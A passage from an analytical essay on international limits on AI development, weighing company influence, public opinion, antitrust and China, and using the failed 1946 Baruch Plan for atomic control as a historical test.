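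Companies have probably had more influence over ideas than over votes. The clearest example is the warning that regulation would help China. Opponents of AI rules have used it for years, whatever China's aims really are. AI could make such persuasion cheaper. Barnett cites an AI company that apparently funded an AI-written news site to discredit its critics.

The companies' influence also has limits. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the industry's leaders were becoming "a monumental political liability" in Washington. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's November proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

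### Whether voters could outweigh the companies

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly or more safely. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% wanted the United States to set safety guardrails and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

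Congress has not acted on AI, although the public wants it to. A popular view can have little effect on policy if few people base their vote on it. Suppose 64% of a district's voters want slower AI, but only 1% would change their vote over it. A candidate who expects to win by five points can safely ignore the majority's view. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a great deal at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. That description fits AI companies and the general public well.

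Sanders said after the elections that AI had become a major campaign issue across the country. Transformer found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be true, because candidates often campaign on issues that change few votes. Much of the campaigning was about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. A voter angry that a data centre has raised her electricity bill might support a limit on compute, but Congress could also satisfy her by making the data centre pay more for power.

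People who support guardrails at home do not necessarily support a treaty. The surveys described earlier found Americans undecided about both international rules and a slowdown. Their answers probably depend heavily on how pollsters ask the question. Respondents who hear only about slowing American AI may say no because they fear China, although a treaty would bind China as well. If they are asked only about a treaty to keep AI safe, they may say yes without realising that it would bring Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

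Public opinion could still become more important. House members face voters every two years, and Newsweek describes a new bipartisan caucus and many pending bills for the Congress that meets in January. But these bills are about domestic rules. A formal treaty would need the votes of two thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators could block it even if most of the public supported it.

### Whether governments would agree without company influence

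The argument depends most on its third premise, since companies might be powerful without being the reason that states compete. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves weaken this premise. They wrote that Washington and Beijing each fear the other's lead in AI more than any risk from the technology, and that both would regard a pause as unilateral disarmament. Governments with that view would race even if no company lobbied them. Chesterman also names two causes besides the power of companies, the fear of losing innovation and the weakness of international institutions, and both would remain if companies lost their power.

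In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading AI laboratories asked for limits. If company opposition had been the main obstacle, governments should then have acted, so their response was a partial test. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported three days after Amodei's first essay that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. Eleven weeks after the essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. The US government agreed to an incident channel with China in September but refused the stronger measures the executives wanted.

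The test has flaws. Eleven weeks is a short time to pass a law, particularly with an election in the middle. Chip makers, investors and other developers had not all changed their minds. The industry had also spent years telling officials in Washington that the United States must win a race. Those officials may have been repeating what executives once taught them, and a company could not undo that belief just by publishing an essay.

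AI companies would keep their structural leverage even if all of them supported limits on AI. Chatham House observes that countries such as the United Kingdom have tied their plans for growth to AI and put innovation ahead of regulation. Their governments would still worry about the economic cost of limits. Barnett considers companies' political influence reversible but thinks a society's dependence on AI would be difficult to reverse, and in his analysis each makes the other worse. On this view, governments will find it harder each year to accept limits, as more hospitals, offices and armed forces come to rely on AI.

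The third premise is therefore the weakest. Company influence probably makes governments more reluctant to accept limits, and it may explain why some national rules are mild or late. The evidence does not show that the United States and China would have agreed without that influence.

### Why the company heads do not simply agree to stop

If a few executives are powerful enough to block an agreement, they may also be powerful enough to make one. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026), who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, observed in April that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk, and asked what prevents them from agreeing to pause. She argued that they are rich, clever and well connected, and could surely get help from others and work out how to verify a deal. She asked the same question about China's leader,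 and thought that someone could probably reach him, reason with him or offer him something he wants.

In September, four rivals who rarely agree endorsed a slower pace on the same day. This answered part of her question, since it showed that personal hostility did not make agreement impossible. But they did not stop development. Anthropic later delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks, which the AI Futures Project estimated would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

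The simplest explanation for why AI companies keep building advanced AI is that at least some of them do not want to stop. Amodei wrote in November that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He argues that a careful company in the lead can get others to adopt better practices because they compete with it for staff and customers. An executive who thinks his own company is the most careful has a reason to stay in the race even if he believes the race is dangerous, and several executives can think this at once.

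Competition law is another obstacle. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the argument that competition would endanger public safety. A joint pause could look like an agreement among competitors to withhold better products. Sacks dismissed this worry in September and told the companies to stop pretending that they needed a waiver "so you can form a cartel". He argued that if they did not want superintelligence, they could promise each other not to create it. His assurance has limited value because he is not a prosecutor or a judge, and state governments and private companies can also sue. Congress could remove the obstacle with a narrow exemption for safety agreements. Competition law is a weaker explanation for why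 individual companies have not held back than for why they have no pact, since each can legally slow down on its own.

Investors limit what the executives can promise. A founder who owns his company can change its direction, but most of these executives keep their power only while they keep making progress. Hassabis works for a subsidiary of Alphabet, whose shareholders have paid for the data centres. When OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, he returned within days and most of the board left. Chesterman takes this as a sign that financial interests prevail over a company's stated mission. An executive who paused development for years might lose his investors, his best researchers or his job, and a successor might resume the work. Altman seems to have had such pressure in mind when he postponed OpenAI's public share offering. According to Berkowitz, he said the company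 had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company.

A pact also gets harder to trust as more companies join. In the earlier stag hunt, a player should hold back if it is more than two thirds confident that its rival will too. Suppose each company is 90% likely to keep its word, independently of the others. In a pact of four companies, the chance that a company's three partners all comply is 0.9³, or 73%, which is above the threshold. With a fifth company, the chance that all four partners comply drops to 0.9⁴, or 66%, just below it. But Meta and the Chinese laboratories would have to join as well, or the pact would only change which company led.

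Grace is right that AI company leaders have not tried everything within their power, but a lasting halt would still need governments. An American executive could probably get a meeting with Xi Jinping, but only the US government can offer what he is most likely to want from the United States, such as an end to export controls or lower tariffs. Executives could, however, let outsiders verify what they are building, which would leave governments with less to negotiate. Anthropic has begun to work with evaluators inside the company.

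### How far the argument applies to China

The argument is about democracies, where companies can pay for election campaigns and voters can punish politicians. China's companies cannot gain power this way. The Chinese government cracked down on its technology sector between 2020 and 2023, and Chesterman notes that this wiped trillions of dollars off the value of its companies and led Alibaba to split into six units. He considers China the only country to have successfully broken up its technology giants. Bremmer and Suleyman also say that much of their thesis does not apply to China because it has bound its companies into the state.

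Beijing nevertheless needs these companies, because it wants faster growth and independence from American technology and relies on private developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba for much of its advanced AI. In February 2025 Xi held a televised meeting with leading entrepreneurs, including Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, who had largely disappeared from public life during the crackdown. Technology companies therefore have structural leverage in China too, though one that used it openly would take a serious risk. Chesterman's draft adds that authoritarian governments can use technology companies to strengthen their own power, for instance by buying surveillance tools. A limit that weakened those companies could then weaken the state's control over the public.

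China is a weak test of the third premise. If company influence were what prevented governments from accepting limits, China's government, which has strong control over its companies, should be readier than America's to accept them. Chinese officials do sound more willing, but China is also behind in AI and so has less to lose from limits. Whether or not this control makes China readier to sign a treaty, it would affect how the treaty worked. The government could order its laboratories to stop without winning a vote or a lawsuit. It could also order one of them to continue in secret, and China has no independent courts, opposition parties or free press that might reveal it.

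## The failed 1946 plan for atomic energy as a test of these explanations

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up and proposed an international authority to control atomic energy everywhere, but the Soviet Union would not accept the terms. Advocates of limits on AI cite this case more than any other. It also helps test the explanations in the earlier sections, because historians can now read much of what the two governments said in private, though far more from the American side than from the Soviet side.

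### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

The UN General Assembly set up a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to propose controls. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led the committee that prepared the American position. The committee relied on a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a government power company. The board's leading scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

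The board's report, published in March, proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. The report rejected the alternative of banning bombs and sending inspectors to check. Much of the work needed for atomic power is also needed for bombs, so inspectors would constantly have to judge what a plant's owner intended. Under the proposed plan, if anyone other than the authority ran a dangerous plant, that alone would prove a violation. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would end up with most of them if the arrangement collapsed.

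President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a history written for Congress, records that Baruch drew his team mostly from banking and mining, and that he did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the report. He kept the authority but left more of the mining and refining to private business. His most important addition was automatic penalties. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the original report as relying on openness and cooperation.

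Baruch told the commission on 14 June that violators must face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", according to the text of his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such a penalty. Baruch wanted to remove the veto in this one field because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within a year.

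Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the controls were working. One of the plan's first stages was a survey of the world's uranium. The Soviet Union would therefore have to reveal its deposits while the United States could still abandon the process and keep its bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a "hidden U.S. veto". Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, made the same criticism at the time. He said that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game.

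### Gromyko's counterproposal and the vote

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order of steps. All countries would first sign a treaty outlawing atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months. According to the newspaper report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, they would also pass laws within six months to punish violations. Committees would work out the methods of control. The United States would therefore have had to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

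| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The authority owns and runs them | The authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| American bombs | Handed over in the last stage | Disposed of once controls work | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment | Left largely open | Automatic, with no veto | National laws, and Security Council action subject to the veto |

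Stalin's papers show that the Soviet side moved slightly in the next six months, although Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* states that neither side "budged an inch". In July Gromyko called the importance of inspection greatly exaggerated, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. In October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. But these would have come under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and Moscow still wanted the ban first.

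At the end of December, the commission voted 10 to 0 for a report based largely on Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, a collection of press reports, describes Gromyko asking again that day for an early ban, while the majority insisted that any ban belonged in a wider treaty on control. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. By 1959, the two countries together had more than 10,000 warheads.

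### Which explanations fit

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to produce it. If the plan would have failed even with any single cause removed, historians cannot tell from the outcome which cause mattered most, but they can learn from letters, memoirs and minutes which ones were at work.

The evidence of distrust is strong. Early in 1946 the American public learned of a Soviet spy ring, although historians disagree about how much the spying changed American policy. Soviet leaders also had good reason to fear inspectors. The United States could have used a map of their atomic sites as a list of targets, and several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine inspections that would have given Washington enough information without Moscow seeing them as a threat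 to its existence. The trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe was therefore present from the start of the nuclear age.

The veto caused the loudest argument but probably mattered little. Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that delegates privately called Baruch's clause on the veto "unrealistic". Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all saw that the veto would be irrelevant in a real crisis, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it regardless of the Security Council's rules. Baruch had stressed his clause so much in public that he found it hard to give way.

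Sovereignty mattered more than the veto. The Spectator (1946) observed that every state would have to surrender sovereign rights to the new authority, which would have run plants on Soviet soil. *Cold War to Code War*, from the campaign group ControlAI, concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. But Moscow also objected to who would hold the power. The United States and its allies had a majority in the UN, and Skobeltsyn expected the authority to be American in practice. Soviet scientists raised much the same objection to Einstein's proposal for world government a year later. Washington protected its own sovereignty too, since Baruch made the offer subject to American "constitutional processes".

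The dispute over the order of steps was about unequal power. Each government wanted the other to give up its advantage first. The United States was rapidly sending its soldiers home and counted on the bomb to offset the large Soviet army in Europe. Whichever side disarmed first would have been exposed until the other followed. Zaidi and Dafoe think a deal would have been easier if the two had been equal in both kinds of force. As in the earlier bargaining example, a country that expected to stay ahead had little reason to offer good terms.

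American officials badly overestimated how long they would stay ahead. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed American science during the war, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, usually estimated twenty years, partly because he believed that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the world's uranium output. The first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. Anyone who believed Groves would have seen the American monopoly as too valuable to trade away. Still, a more accurate forecast might have strengthened the case for a preventive attack as much as the case for a treaty.

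There is less evidence that the governments misread each other's intentions. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If so, Stalin judged Truman much as Truman's advisers judged Stalin. By the middle of 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American government had lost hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet government was doing the same, while trying to learn what it could about the American programme.

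Some historians doubt that any agreement was possible. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway writes that Stalin began a crash programme in August 1945 to build the bomb, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Holloway finds that Stalin followed the talks closely, but does not take this as a sign that Stalin thought agreement possible or even wanted it. Barton Bernstein, who studied the American side, concluded in 1974 that neither government would take the risks that the other required.

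Oppenheimer and his colleagues seem to have believed that their plan could work, so the effort was not entirely a sham. Oppenheimer asked for the United States to withdraw from the talks only in 1947, after losing faith in Soviet intentions. Once each government expected the other to refuse, a proposal was mainly useful for making the other side look responsible for the failure, which helps explain the insincerity.

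Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer or better-informed policy would have saved the plan. They think it could have succeeded only in a very different situation, for instance if Stalin had died in 1945 and his successors had been more accommodating. The case therefore supports explanations based on distrust and conflicting interests more than those based on simple misunderstanding. It is weaker evidence on whether a better first offer might have led to a smaller agreement, such as an early limit on testing, because neither government seriously tried for one.

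### A failure without powerful technology companies

Governments owned and paid for nearly all atomic technology in 1946. Private companies ran some of the American plants under contract, but none could sell a bomb or build one without permission. The plan still failed, so this kind of failure can happen without powerful technology companies. This counts against the idea that governments would agree on AI if the companies stopped interfering.

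AI companies could still prevent an agreement that governments would otherwise reach, and the failure of the 1946 plan does not show otherwise. Other groups also had something to lose in 1946. Groves and the armed services opposed giving up the bomb, and the services competed with each other for control of it. Business had some influence too. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch may have changed the plan partly to protect private companies' freedom in the new industry. An AI agreement would face both kinds of pressure, since armed forces want AI and companies already sell it.

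### Starting without the great powers

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI draws a lesson about how to negotiate from the 1946 talks, which depended on two governments and could be stopped by either. In *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, Guerreschi and Savio propose a process that no single state could block. As few as seven states from different parts of the world would begin it and recruit dozens more. The participating states would hold an open constituent assembly to write the founding charter of a new organisation. The charter would take effect once 65% of them ratified it, and the United States and China could join at any time.

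The model is the founding of the United States. Under their first constitution, the thirteen American states could change the rules only if all of them agreed, and in 1782 Rhode Island alone blocked a tax on imports that Congress badly needed. Delegates from five states met at Annapolis in 1786 and called for a larger convention, which met in Philadelphia the next year. It wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine states had ratified it, but only in the states that had done so. Rhode Island sent no delegates to Philadelphia, but it could not stop the other states from adopting the new constitution.

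A 2024 essay from the same campaign, *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, proposes that votes in the assembly at first depend on a country's population and economic output. Members would share a public-private AI laboratory costing at least $15 billion, intended to give states a reason to join early.

The American precedent is weaker than it looks. The thirteen states shared a language and similar laws, had just fought a war together and already had a weak common government. The seven founders of an AI assembly might have none of these. The nine-state rule also worked because the large states joined. Virginia and New York ratified within weeks of the ninth state, and without them the new country would have been physically divided. Rhode Island joined in 1790, after the Senate voted to cut off trade with it. A group of smaller countries could hardly put that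 kind of pressure on the United States or China.

The United States and China could both stay out of the assembly, and its charter would not bind them if they did. Its rules would then not cover the two leading states, which are the most able to break them. The proposed laboratory might not help much, because its budget is little more than Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI, and if it succeeded it would add another competitor to the race. The assembly could still be useful as a place to prepare a treaty that the great powers might later want.

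Guerreschi and Savio also understate how hard the veto was to remove in 1946. They write that both the American and the Soviet proposals would have avoided the veto, but Gromyko insisted on keeping it.

The coalition has since focused first on the great powers. In an undated appeal for funds, apparently written in late 2025 or early 2026, Guerreschi argues that a perfect treaty signed by 100 countries "won't matter unless the US-China sign it as well". The campaign, then running on about $7,500 a month, was trying to reach about a dozen people who might persuade Trump to propose a treaty jointly with Xi. They included JD Vance, Sam Altman, Steve Bannon and, despite his warnings about a one-world state, Peter Thiel.

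This approach addresses the assembly's main weakness, but it lets either leader refuse, which is the problem the assembly was meant to solve. It also depends on keeping a president interested. Zaidi and Dafoe found that support from hard-headed officials was crucial to international control in 1946, but most of them dropped the idea when relations with Moscow worsened. Guerreschi expected four meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026. By early December they had met three times without agreeing to limit AI development.

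### Whether to reconsider an international monopoly

The central idea of the 1946 report still has defenders. Emery‑Xu and colleagues argue that an international monopoly on the most advanced AI "should be considered again", mainly because it would need less intrusive inspection than a limit on training. No state or company outside the monopoly could have enough computing power to develop such AI, so inspectors would mostly look for large groups of chips without needing to know what the chips were doing. The 1946 report made the same argument about atomic plants.

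They add that a monopoly pooling several major powers' resources might get so far ahead that nobody would think it worth trying to catch up. As in Plan A, the data centres could be built where rivals could destroy them, in this case if one member tried to take over the organisation. The dangers are also large, because a state could capture the organisation from within and poorer countries would have little reason to trust it. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think it is too early to choose between a monopoly and other agreements, but consider a non-proliferation system more feasible for now. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) is more sceptical, concluding from 1946 that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly.

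An AI monopoly would have to control chips as the 1946 authority would have controlled uranium. Its backers could overestimate that control, as Groves did when he thought his side had nearly all the uranium. The Soviet Union found enough of its own. Advanced chips are much harder to make than uranium is to find, so control of them might last longer, but it would weaken as China's chip industry grew and training methods improved.

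An international monopoly on advanced AI would also disrupt far more business than one on atomic energy would have in 1946, when the technology had hardly any commercial value and the first large power stations were a decade away. Companies already earn money from AI in much of the economy. An international authority would have to take over their most advanced work or forbid it, and governments would have to compensate the owners or fight them in court.

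AI is also far easier to copy than a bomb. A state that stole a bomb from the authority proposed in 1946 would have needed uranium or plutonium to make another, whereas a thief who copied the weights of an AI monopoly's best model could run as many copies as the available chips allowed. An AI authority would therefore have to protect its files at least as carefully as its buildings.

AI also changes faster than nuclear technology did. The UN commission voted six and a half months after Baruch's speech, a delay nearly as long as the American lead over China in AI models. The value of more nuclear weapons levelled off once each superpower could survive an attack and strike back. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having, so the temptation to leave an agreement might keep growing.

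The number of developers has grown too. In 1946 one government had the bomb, and a few others were trying to build it. Several American and Chinese companies now develop advanced AI, and many more could if training became cheaper. But the United States and China still have most of the world's AI compute, and both can regulate the companies on their territory. A first agreement would therefore need the consent of two governments, as one did in 1946.
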